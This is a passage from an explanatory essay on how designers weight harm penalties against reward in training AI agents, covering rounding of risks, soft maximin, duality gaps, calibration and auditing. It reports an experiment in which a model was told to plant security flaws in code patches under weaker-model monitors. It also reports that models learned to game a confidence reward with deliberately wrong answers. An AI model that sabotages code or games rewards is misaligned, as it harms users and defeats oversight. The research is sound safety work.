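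Barrington replies that the agent should round the expected weight of each action's possible violations to the nearest multiple of some unit, prefer actions with the lowest rounded weight, and use ordinary value to choose between ties. Suppose the unit is 0.1 and a threat to ruin one customer has a weight of 1. A message with a 3% chance of being such a threat has an expected weight of 0.03, which rounds to zero, so profit can justify it. A message with a 30% chance has an expected weight of 0.3, which rounding leaves unchanged, so the agent rejects it if any alternative rounds to less.

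Other philosophers have proposed ignoring small probabilities. Barrington objects that this treats a small risk to one person the same as an equally small risk to a billion people. Rounding the expected weight avoids this problem, because a 3% risk of ruining one customer rounds to zero, but a 3% risk of ruining a hundred has an expected weight of 3.

Rounding still creates a sharp cutoff. With a unit of 0.1, an expected weight of 0.049 becomes zero and 0.051 becomes 0.1, which no profit can justify if a safer option exists. Barrington accepts this cutoff, because an agent that could always take a little more risk for enough gain would be maximising expected value. But designers have to choose the unit, and a larger unit lets profit justify larger risks.

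An agent could also divide a large risk into small ones. A hundred messages, each with a 1% chance of being a threat, contain one threat on average, but the risk of each message rounds to zero. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the agent takes more risks. The agent would then need a running total of its risks, like the total in Craftax.

A stranger consequence appears in a case Barrington calls Ronnie's Revolver. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, firing would kill Amber, but many other people would die if Ronnie didn't fire. If an empty chamber is in place, firing would only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

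Ronnie should not fire if he knows that the chamber is loaded, or if he knows that it is empty. But when he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing counts as zero, and he should fire because he might save lives. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if an act is right whether or not some fact is true, it is right when the fact is unknown. Barrington accepts the violation, because uncertainty makes the risk permissible without removing the possible benefit.

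Critics can object that agents who break such principles may make choices that are certain to leave them worse off. Barrington answers that an absolutist doesn't judge acts by outcomes alone, so giving up a better outcome to keep a duty is not a failure by the absolutist's own standards.

To train an agent in this way, designers would penalise the risk it took instead of the harm that followed. Barrington's example is a painkiller that cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. The trainer penalises the agent for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. A second design pairs a module that maximises reward with another that vetoes unacceptably risky actions. The first module should learn to stop proposing such actions.

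### When rules conflict

Suppose the negotiating agent has an absolute duty to be truthful and another never to threaten. A customer asks what will happen if it refuses the new price, and the true answer is that the wholesaler will stop supplying it. If the agent has to answer, it may have no reply that satisfies both duties.

*LPPG-RL* (2025) addresses a similar problem in safe reinforcement learning, where an unordered set of constraints can be impossible to satisfy when they conflict. It ranks the constraints. LexiSafe has a version for several ranked costs, which might put avoiding collisions first, obeying traffic rules second and comfort third.

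A ranking determines what the agent does, but a strict one gives the lower duty no weight. If avoiding threats ranks above honesty, even a tiny reduction in the threat score justifies a lie. Rounding the threat scores makes this less extreme, because two replies with nearly equal scores usually round to the same number, and the agent then picks the more honest one. Rounding also helps when every option carries an unacceptable risk, since the agent can choose the much more beneficial of two almost equally risky acts. Eckersley would instead allow the agent to treat the options as incomparable and seek human supervision.

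### Expected Moral Shortfall

Some designers may want to focus on the worst cases without making any limit absolute. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2026) adapts a measure of financial risk for this purpose. Expected shortfall is the average result in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. That average is 0.1 for an agent that makes a threat scored 0.1 in every negotiation, and 1 for an agent that threatens ruin, scored 1, in one negotiation out of ten. The figures for the worst tenth of Craftax episodes are the same kind of measure.

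Aijaz and colleagues multiply the shortfall by a weight and add this penalty to the ordinary loss, so a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh it. They tested the method on university admissions and loan approvals, using a share θ to set how many of the worst cases count. Without the penalty, accuracy was 98.3% on admissions and 91.9% on loans. With it, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.1% on admissions and from 91.0% to 89.0% on loans as θ rose from 5% to 8%.

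These figures measure how much accuracy was lost, but not how much the worst decisions improved. The published formula also mistakenly calls for the threshold that minimizes an expression with no minimum, since the expression decreases without limit as the threshold falls. It also divides by zero at θ = 1, a setting for which Aijaz and colleagues report results.

### Soft maximin functions

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, start from the maximin rule, which judges an action by the objective on which it does worst. Their softer versions transform the score on each objective so that losses count for more than gains, then add up the results. In the version that did best overall, a gain of x counts as ln(x + 1) and a loss of x counts as −(e^x − 1). The gain needed to offset a loss rises very quickly:

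| Loss on one objective | Gain needed on another |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 594 |
| 3 | 194 million |

Reward can therefore offset small violations at a nearly fixed rate, while practically no amount can offset large ones. But this depends on the scale of the scores. If the gravest threat counts as a loss of 1, a gain of 4.6 offsets it. If designers multiply threat scores by 3, the agent would need a gain of 194 million. Eckersley objects that such functions still contain an exchange rate between objectives, and here the scale determines that rate.

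Smith and colleagues compared their functions with a thresholded lexicographic method in four small grid worlds, with tasks such as carrying bottles without dropping them and pushing a box without trapping it in a corner. All the methods eventually performed about equally well. During learning, with the original reward scales, the logarithmic and exponential version scored 5.57 in the world with breakable bottles, compared with 2.55 for the lexicographic method. The two were within 5% of each other in the other three worlds. A version with a squared penalty on safety violations did much worse than both in three worlds and slightly better in the fourth.

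The overall score in these tests was itself a weighted sum, in which one unit of safety counted as much as 10 to 50 units of task performance. Smith and colleagues also applied their functions to the agent's estimates of expected future reward, which already average over possible outcomes. A rare, grave harm could therefore still be averaged away among harmless outcomes.

With many objectives, almost every action is bad for at least one of them, so an agent that weighs losses heavily may do nothing. Smith and colleagues propose that the agent ask a human when the soft maximin function rules out an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan remains. The negotiating agent would then ask a manager at the wholesaler before sending a lucrative but possibly threatening message.

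## Whether any fixed weight gives the behaviour wanted

There isn't always a fixed weight that produces the behaviour designers want. If there were, budgets and multipliers would only be ways of finding it. Convex problems have such a weight, apart from possible ties, but training a neural network is generally not convex. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which every weight fails.

### A problem that no weighted sum solves

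In the example, a system chooses a number x between 0 and π/2. Its task loss is cos x, and the severity of its threat, sin x, must not exceed a limit ε. As x rises, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and the severity rises from 0 to 1. The best permitted choice is therefore the largest x within the limit, arcsin ε. With ε = 0.5, x is about 0.52 and the loss is about 0.87.

With a proportional penalty, the system minimises cos x + w · sin x instead. The graph of this sum is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end:

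- If w is less than 1, the system chooses x = π/2, the gravest threat, and ignores the limit.
- If w is more than 1, it chooses x = 0 and makes no threat, although the limit permits a moderate one.
- If w equals 1, the two ends tie, and neither is the right answer.

No weight w makes the system choose a severity of 0.5. Raising the severity from 0 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.13, so the system chooses 0.5 over 0 only if w is below 0.27. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.87, so the system chooses 0.5 over 1 only if w is above 1.73. The negotiating agent would have the same problem if each extra unit of severity gained it more than the last.

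Setting w to the optimal multiplier, about 0.58, doesn't help. The penalised loss then has zero slope at the right answer, as it would in a convex problem, but here that point is a maximum, and every other choice has a lower penalised loss.

Optimisation theorists have long known that weighted sums have this weakness. Plotting loss against severity for every x gives a quarter-circle that bulges away from the origin. Outcomes with the same penalised loss lie on a straight line. Lowering that loss moves the line towards the origin, and the last point of the curve it touches is always an end, so minimising the weighted sum never selects a trade-off in between.

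### Penalising only the excess

Ramirez and colleagues direct this criticism at weighted sums and expressly exempt methods that penalise violations. Their example supports the exemption. The table shows which severity minimises the total loss under four fixed penalties when the limit is 0.5.

| Fixed penalty | Weight | Severity chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, w · sin x | below 1 / above 1 | 1 / 0 |
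| Squared, w · sin² x | below 1 / above 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Linear hinge, w · max(0, sin x − 0.5) | above 1.73 | 0.5 |
| Squared hinge, w · max(0, sin x − 0.5)² | 10 | 0.53 |

Squaring the whole score changes nothing here. The hinge penalties work because they are zero for severities within the limit, so a weight large enough to rule out the most severe threat doesn't push the system to zero severity. Designers who use a hinge have to state a limit, but they can keep the weight fixed.

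The squared hinge also makes the gravest threat the best choice if its weight is below about 3.3. At any weight, π/2 remains a local minimum because sin x is nearly flat close to it, so training that starts nearby may never leave.

Ramirez and colleagues solved the example with an adjusting multiplier. For each of eight limits ε from 0.1 to 0.8, the method settled at arcsin ε to three significant figures. They had to use PI control because a plain multiplier keeps oscillating around the answer.

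### When the best policy is a mixture

Weighted sums can also fail in reinforcement learning, where an agent can randomise. Suppose policy A gets a reward of 10 per episode at a cost of 2, policy B gets a reward of 4 at a cost of 0, and the average cost must not exceed 1. With a weight of w, A scores 10 − 2w and B scores 4, so the agent follows A if w is below 3 and B if w is above 3.

The best permitted behaviour is to follow A and B half the time each, which earns 7 at a cost of exactly 1. At w = 3, A, B and every mixture of them score 4, so the agent has no reason to choose equal shares.

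*ReLOAD* (2023) uses "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that putting the optimal multipliers into the reward solves the constrained problem. A problem with one fixed reward always has a best policy that never randomises, but in some constrained problems every best policy randomises. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice does equally well with any strategy. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper, so only the even mixture is safe for her.

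*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time watching each of two regions and as much as possible of the rest in a third region between them. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each step achieves this. If the designers reward time in each watched region with a fixed weight, the agent neglects one of the regions, unless both weights are exactly 1, in which case all policies score equally.

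A hinge can again help if it applies to the policy's average cost, since any weight above 3 then makes the equal mixture of A and B the single best choice. If it applies to each episode separately, the agent compares 10 − w with 4 and picks one policy as before.

But designers cannot attach an average's excess over its limit to individual actions. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that a family of goals, including limits on expected cost, cannot be expressed as a fixed reward for each state and action. Training therefore has to keep estimating the average cost and changing the reward accordingly, even if the weight on the hinge stays the same.

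### Zero duality gap

Defenders of a fixed weight can appeal to a theorem about duality. For any weight λ, take the highest achievable value of

reward − λ · (cost − d)

This is never lower than the constrained optimum, and the difference at the best λ is the duality gap. For policies A and B, a λ of 2 or 4 gives 8 and a λ of 3 gives 7. The equal mixture also earns 7, so the gap is zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets the budget with room to spare.

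The proof considers how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Any two policies' frequencies can be blended in any proportion, and some policy has the blended frequencies. Expected reward and cost depend linearly on these frequencies, so they blend in the same proportion. With randomised policies allowed, the trade-off curve between reward and cost therefore never bends inward.

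Randomising would also close the duality gap in the cosine example. A system that chose x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half would have an average severity of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, compared with a loss of 0.87 at x = arcsin 0.5. The gap of 0.37 arises because the system must commit to a single x.

For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. They acknowledge that commonly used networks generally cannot, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A negotiating agent built this way could not make no threat half the time and the gravest threat the other half.

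The gap can also reappear if designers are unsure how the environment will respond and want the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive but disappears when the uncertainty is removed.

Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and budgets give the same set of trade-offs. In a 2021 paper, the same four researchers qualify this. When the gap is zero, designers who know the best weight can calculate how much reward is achievable within the budget, but they may still not know which policy achieves it, because the policy they want may be one of many that tie at that weight.

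### Leaving the multiplier running

Adjusting the weight during training has the same difficulty, because the agent keeps alternating between A and B until training stops. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the weight, λ, after training. They make λ one of the agent's inputs and train the agent to follow the best policy for each value.

Suppose λ starts at 0, rises by 2 for each unit an episode's cost is over budget, and falls by 2 for each unit it is under. The agent follows A twice, which raises λ to 4. It then follows B, which lowers λ to 2, and alternates between the two policies from then on. Its long-run average reward is 7 at an average cost of 1, and no single value of λ produces that behaviour.

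Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the long-run average cost stays within the budget with probability one, and the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. They also tested the method on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in all 100 runs.

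This solution is unattractive for an agent that can threaten people. The agent would make grave threats to some customers and none to others, which a limit on each episode would forbid. The solution also requires accurate threat scores from live negotiations. Methods such as those in *ReLOAD* and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) aim to make the final policy itself the right mixture, but it would still threaten some customers at random.

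*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that random choices are hard to justify in many applications because they raise questions of accountability and explanation. Without randomising, the agent in the example must choose B and earns 4 instead of 7. In larger problems, checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### The cost of finding a weight

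Even where a suitable weight exists, designers have to find it. Ramirez and colleagues measured the effort this takes by repeating an experiment from *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022). The task was to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits while removing half of its connections. The fixed penalty applied to the number of connections kept.

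The first two weights tried, 0.001 and 1, kept 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections. Bisection, which repeatedly tries a weight midway between one that is too low and one that is too high, took five more runs. These kept 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%. A constrained method needs only one run to reach the target.

The comparison depends on how much precision the designers need. The fourth bisection run, at 46.9%, met the requirement, but the fifth missed it by half a percentage point. A designer who would accept anything between 45% and 55% could have stopped after two runs. Ramirez and colleagues say that removing too many connections hurts performance, but training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, so a poor weight did little visible damage to performance in this case.

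The constrained method added little to the time per run. Median training time rose by 1.6% in the digit task, from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes, and by 5.2% in the task of sorting 200 points into two classes, from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds. Neither difference is much larger than the variation between runs. At about eight minutes each, the seven penalised runs would take nearly an hour.

In the sorting task, only one of twenty fixed penalty weights had given an intermediate share. The constrained method came within a quarter of a percentage point of the 70% target for fifteen of twenty step sizes. At the smallest step sizes, it was too slow to reach the target. Some of its advantage may come from the multiplier responding to the true share, whereas the fixed penalty used a smooth approximation.

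Neither task involves threats. Removed connections and points assigned to a class are easy to count exactly, whereas a threat score is an estimate. Ramirez and colleagues also compared constraints only with weighted sums. They did not try a fixed hinge, which they exempt from their criticism and which might have needed much less tuning.

Searching for weights takes more runs when there are several requirements. Designers who tried every combination of seven weights for each of two penalties would need 49 runs.

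### Replies from defenders of a fixed weight

Designers who want no threats at all can avoid most of these difficulties. *ReLOAD* notes that a weighted sum can come close to the constrained solution when the limit is near the highest or lowest achievable value. With a limit of zero, any weight above 3 selects policy B, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0 in the cosine example. Weighted sums miss only the intermediate trade-offs, and many people would say an agent should not make even moderate threats.

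Another reply is that language-model training usually includes a KL penalty, which breaks the ties. Suppose this penalty has strength 1 and pulls the agent towards an earlier version that followed A and B equally often. The agent then follows A half the time at w = 3 and 27% of the time at w = 3.5. If the earlier version followed A 90% of the time, the agent follows each half the time at a weight of about 4.1. So some fixed weight does produce the right mixture, though designers still have to find it. With a KL penalty a tenth as strong, the jump largely returns, and raising w from 3 to 3.1 cuts A's share from 50% to 12%.

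*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with a KL term, each weight has exactly one best distribution over actions, and raising the weight never raises the predicted cost. The proof holds the agent's history fixed and covers only the predicted cost of the next step, so it doesn't guarantee that a higher weight will lower the total cost of an episode.

Defenders of a fixed penalty can also let the agent keep track of its total cost. Suppose its allowance grows by 1 each episode, and it loses a flat amount greater than 3 after every episode that leaves its total cost above the allowance. Alternating between B and A is then optimal in the long run, earning an average of 7 within the budget. The penalty stays fixed, and the running total replaces the multiplier. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*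 (2023) takes this approach and reports that it outperformed leading methods on reward, on enforcing the limits, or on both. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks a running total, but keeps the adjustment to the reward bounded, whereas an earlier method imposed an infinite penalty.

Adjusting the multipliers can make them oscillate and overshoot. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a model that meets a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data.

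*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tests agents on unseen tasks with either a fixed weight, chosen beforehand on training tasks, or a weight that changed after each episode. Agents with the changing weight had a lower average cost in four of five environments. In the fifth, a running robot, both their cost and their reward were higher.

### A test that could decide between them

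A more decisive experiment would train language-model agents to negotiate. The experimenters would set several limits in advance on the share of negotiations that contain a threat, such as 0%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and human reviewers would judge which messages were threats. The experimenters would compare a proportional penalty, a fixed hinge on the average, and an adjusting multiplier, giving each method the same total computing time, counting failed attempts to find a weight. They would then test the saved models on new customers, with λ held fixed.

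If the critics of fixed weights are right, the proportional penalty should miss the intermediate limits however finely the experimenters search, jumping from too many threats to almost none. If the defenders are right, the experimenters should need only a few runs to find a weight that brings threats close to each limit, with about as much profit as the multiplier achieves. If the fixed hinge did as well as the multiplier, the multiplier's advantage would come from stating a limit and not from adjusting the weight. The experimenters should also repeat the test with a weaker KL penalty, since the defenders' case depends partly on how strong that penalty is.

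## How the weight is set and how errors in it show

A weight of 10 may be heavy or light, depending on how designers measure reward and threats. The weight is an exchange rate, in units of reward per unit of threat score. If the designers double every reward and leave the penalty alone, the agent maximises

2r − w · c = 2 · (r − (w/2) · c)

The 2 outside the brackets doesn't change which behaviour scores highest, so the agent behaves as if the weight had halved.

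The right weight also depends on the scale of the threat score. If a new detector rates severity from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1 and w stays the same, a proportional penalty becomes ten times as large and a squared penalty a hundred times as large. Designers who borrow a weight from another project therefore need to know that project's scales and penalty shape.

### What normalisation fixes

Designers can remove arbitrary units by dividing the reward and the threat score by some typical size, such as their standard deviations, so that switching from dollars to cents changes nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes an older method, Attainable Utility Preservation, that normalises the penalty. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, compared with a default such as doing nothing. It then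 divides that change by how well the agent could pursue those goals after the default. Multiplying the scores for the other goals by ten therefore doesn't change the penalty, but doubling the task reward still halves the penalty's effective weight.

Dividing threat scores by their standard deviation can shrink the penalty for each threat as threats become more common. Suppose an agent makes a threat scored 1 in 1% of negotiations and scores 0 in the rest. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so each threat counts as about 10. If the agent starts threatening in half of its negotiations, the standard deviation rises to 0.5 and each threat counts as only 2. This happens when training keeps updating the standard deviation, so designers can avoid it by measuring the standard deviation once and holding it fixed.

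Normalisation also doesn't produce one weight that suits every task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* measures each action's predicted cost in standard deviations, multiplies it by the weight, and subtracts the result from the action's log-probability, so the units of cost and reward cancel out. At a weight of 1, if one action's predicted cost is one standard deviation above another's, the penalty divides its probability relative to the other by about 2.7. Even so, the heaviest weight that kept the agent's return acceptable was thirty times larger in some environments than in another.

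After normalisation, a weight of 1 means that one standard deviation of reward offsets one standard deviation of threat. The standard deviations describe how the agent behaved when the designers measured it. They don't show how much profit would justify frightening a customer, so somebody has to decide that separately.

### How a weight translates into caution

One way to decide is to ask how sure the agent should be that a message is harmless before sending it. Suppose a harmless message earns 1, silence earns 0, and a threatening message loses t/(1 − t), where t is the required level of confidence. If the message is harmless with probability p, sending it earns on average

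p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so sending is better than staying silent exactly when p is greater than t. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) give this rule for quizzes where a model should answer only if it is confident enough of being right. They credit the rule to Kalai and colleagues.

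The loss t/(1 − t) is a net figure. In the objective r − w · c, an agent that sends a threatening message still receives the ordinary reward of 1, so w has to be 1 larger than that loss.

| Required confidence | Net loss from a threat | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1,000 |

The required confidence also depends on how much the agent gains from the message. If the gain is g whether or not the message is a threat, the agent sends it when p, its confidence that the message is not a threat, is greater than 1 − g/w. At w = 10, a message that gains 1 needs 90% confidence, and one that gains 5 needs only 50%. A fixed weight therefore makes the agent least careful in the negotiations where it has the most to gain. Designers who want the same caution everywhere have to set the weight for the largest gain they expect or scale the penalty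 with the gain.

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, take the first course. They propose a penalty of R/p, where R is the most the agent could earn from its task and p is the minimum probability with which designers want it to respect some right. Taken literally, this penalty is far too low. With p = 0.99, it is about 1.01R, so the agent would still gain from a plan that earns R and has a 98% chance of violating the right. The formula works if p is instead the probability of a violation that designers will tolerate. For 99% respect, p is 0.01 and the penalty is 100R, as in the table.

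Designers can also translate the weight into a rate of threats. An agent that earns 1 per negotiation and loses 10 per grave threat scores higher than an idle agent as long as it makes such threats in fewer than one negotiation in ten. If the designers would rather shut the agent down than let it threaten customers in one negotiation in twelve, a weight of 10 is too low.

All of this assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate. Suppose w is 100 and the agent is 99.5% sure that each of a set of messages is harmless, but only 90% of them are. It sends them, gaining 1 per message but incurring an average penalty of 10. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to be overconfident, both before and after reinforcement learning.

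An agent can also be rewarded for stating its confidence accurately, but too high a weight on that reward can encourage deliberate threats. Tan and colleagues analyse one such scheme for quiz answers. Applied to messages, it would have the agent state a confidence c that its message is harmless, then earn 1 − k(1 − c)² if the message is harmless and −kc² if it is threatening. Suppose k is 3 and a firm message has an even chance of being harmless. An honest agent states 0.5 and earns −0.25 on average. If it instead makes an obvious threat and states a confidence near zero, it earns about zero, which is better. If k is 1 or less, the agent never gains by making deliberate threats in this way. Tan and colleagues report that, under schemes that allowed it, models trained on ordinary question sets did learn the corresponding trick of giving wrong answers with low confidence.

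### Choosing by hand or by a sweep

Designers who set the weight by hand need to know roughly how much actions can gain and what penalty scores harmful actions receive. Overman and Bayati prove a simple bound for an agent that can always fall back on a harmless default. If no action gains more than B over the default, and every harmful action has a penalty score of at least κ, a weight of B/κ or more rules out all harmful actions. The earlier weight of 200 came from the same reasoning, with B = 10 and κ = 0.05.

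The bound depends on the lowest score the detector gives to any threat. If it gives one kind of veiled threat a score of 0.001, the safe weight becomes 10,000. A firm but proper message that scores 0.01 would then lose 100 points, so the weight needed to deter the veiled threat would also make the agent give up ordinary bargaining.

Designers can replace these estimates with a sweep, in which they train or run the agent at several weights and pick one by a rule. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* applies two rules to its sweep of eight weights. The first picks the heaviest weight that keeps more than 75% of the unpenalised return. The second considers only weights no larger than that one whose return is not clearly below the unpenalised level, and picks the one with the fewest episodes over budget.

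| Environment | Weight under the 75% rule | Weight under the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (finding a hidden goal on a grid) | 1 | 0.3 |
| PointGoal (steering a simple robot) | 30 | 1 |
| CarGoal (steering a car-like robot) | 10 | 0.3 |
| HalfCheetah (running under a hidden speed limit) | 10 | 0.3 |
| Ant (running under a hidden speed limit) | 30 | 10 |

In CarGoal, no weight met the second rule, so the experimenters used the one that came closest. In three environments, the two rules give weights that differ by a factor of 30 or more. Choosing 75% is a judgement about how much performance to give up and doesn't depend on how much harm remains, so an agent could lose a quarter of its return and still exceed its budget in a third of its episodes.

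The experimenters used the first rule only to set a ceiling for the weight, which adjusts between episodes while the agent is in use. On the training tasks, the average weight peaked at between 25% and 46% of the ceiling. On new tasks in Ant, the adjusting weight cut the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% with no penalty to 18.4%. But the average excess across all episodes rose from 1.56 to 2.23, so the episodes that went over budget did so by an average of about 12 instead of about 7. A designer who tracked only the number of violations would have seen an improvement and could have missed that the weight was badly matched.

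### Fitting the weight to human feelings

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the weight from human data instead. They used published data on forty participants who chose between a sure payoff and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Sometimes the participants chose for themselves alone, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, the participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

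Mehta and Shah estimated how much each kind of outcome changed participants' happiness ratings. They defined guilt as how much unhappier a participant felt about a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They estimated guilt at 1.118 happiness points and used that number as a penalty weight.

They then trained pairs of AI agents on a similar lottery game. When an agent chose the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average payoff, the agent lost w times the shortfall. The participants had picked the sure payoff 48.4% of the time when choosing for both. The agents picked it as follows:

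| Weight | Sure payoff chosen |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |

The close match at 1.118 is weak evidence that the method works. The standard error of the estimate was 7.39, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −13 to 16, and even the sign is uncertain. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption. They also trained each version only once, so chance may account for part of the gap between weights of 1 and 1.118. For a lottery that pays 15 points above or below its average, the expected penalty is 7.5 points at a weight of 1 and 8.4 at a weight of 1.118.

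The units are a more basic problem. The weight of 1.118 is measured in happiness points per bad outcome, but in the game it multiplies a shortfall in payoff. If the participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would presumably have chosen the sure payoff only 10% to 15% of the time. Designers who want agents to match human choices could search for the weight that best reproduces those choices, instead of deriving it from happiness ratings. They would still have to ask whether people's choices are a good standard, since people also threaten one another.

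### Adjusting the weight to a target rate

Overman and Bayati set an acceptable rate of violations instead of choosing a weight. Their agent picks from a list of possible actions, one of which is a harmless default. Several overseers, usually weaker AI models, score each action. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for the default. The weight rises after a violation and falls after a harmless action, much as a multiplier does in training, but it changes while the agent is in use, without retraining.

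In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, and the shortest patch served as the default. About half the time, the most thorough patch contained a security flaw that the experimenters had told Sonnet to insert. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the patches.

| Target rate | Flawed patches used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
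| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, it stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target, while a rule based on majority votes went well over. But the method takes the target as given, so it can't show whether the target is a good one. With a 5% target, the agent solved 7 more problems than the default would have and used 15 flawed patches, a trade few software companies would accept.

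The other test used text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% led to violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an agent without the penalty. At the 15% target, the agent scored about the same as the unpenalised one, 55.5 points against 54.0. All figures are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

A hundred steps is short for this method. Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the violation rate is at most

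α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where α is the target, λ₀ is the starting weight, η is the step size, and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, a 5% target guarantees only that the rate is below 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. The units of reward also come back here. Doubling the reward doubles λ̄, so the guarantee weakens unless the designers double the step size too.

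The controller needs a report of each violation, and late reports loosen the guarantee further. If the wholesaler learns of a threat only when the customer complains, up to 20 messages later, the bound rises by 20 percentage points after 100 messages and by 2 points after 1,000. A long run of good behaviour also lowers the weight, which can eventually make threats profitable again. That may be tolerable for blunt warnings, but Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

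### Inferring the weight from behaviour

Outsiders usually cannot see the weight in a system's objective, but they can sometimes infer it from the system's behavior. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) describes a method for doing this with systems that make yes-or-no decisions by comparing a score with a threshold.

Suppose a filter blocks draft messages whose threat score is above a threshold. An auditor finds that a slightly lower threshold would block 2 more threats and 18 more harmless messages. If the current threshold is the best one by the system's own objective, the benefit of blocking the 2 threats must equal the loss from blocking the 18 harmless messages, so missing a threat counts nine times as much as blocking a harmless message. This agrees with the confidence rule above, because a message at the threshold is 90% likely to be harmless.

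Bontempi's general formula is

cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed threat = slope · (share of threats / share of harmless messages)

The slope is the rise in the proportion of threats blocked divided by the rise in the proportion of harmless messages blocked. Here it is (2/100)/(18/900) = 1. The ratio of threats to harmless messages is 100/900, or one to nine.

The formula also shows why the same system can imply different values in different places. If the filter moves to a market where half of all drafts are threats, and the slope and threshold stay the same, the implied ratio becomes one to one. Anyone who keeps using it there is accepting that a missed threat is no worse than a blocked harmless message. Bontempi gives the example of a self-driving car trained in the Arizona desert. A driver who accepts its driving style in the centre of Naples implicitly puts a lower weight on human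 life than its designers did.

For choices on a continuous scale, the method compares how each risk changes with the action. Suppose driving slightly faster raises the chance of an accident by 1 in 100,000 and lowers the chance of being late by 1 in 100. If the car's current speed is optimal under its objective, that objective treats an accident as 1,000 times as bad as being late. Over a whole journey, the comparison should use the total change in each risk. Bontempi's published formula instead adds up the ratios from each moment, which would double the resulting weight if a steady journey lasted twice as long.

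An auditor can infer the weight w more precisely under a squared penalty than under a proportional one. Under a squared penalty, the negotiating agent threatens with severity b/(2w), so an auditor who knows that b is 1 and observes a severity of 0.1 can conclude that w is 5. Under a proportional penalty, the agent makes either no threat or the gravest one. If it makes no threat against a customer for whom b is 6 and threatens to ruin one for whom b is 14, the auditor learns only that w is between 6 and 14.

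Bontempi tested the method only in simulations, including one with twenty decision-makers whose true cost ratios he knew. The method assumes that the system is optimal by its own standards. A badly trained filter may miss threats because it cannot recognise them, and the auditor would then wrongly conclude that its objective gives little weight to missed threats.

### When the weight is too low

A weight that looks only slightly too low can have a large effect, because an optimiser picks the highest-scoring behaviour rather than a typical one. Beale and colleagues call the result the Unethical Optimization Principle and model how strong the effect is.

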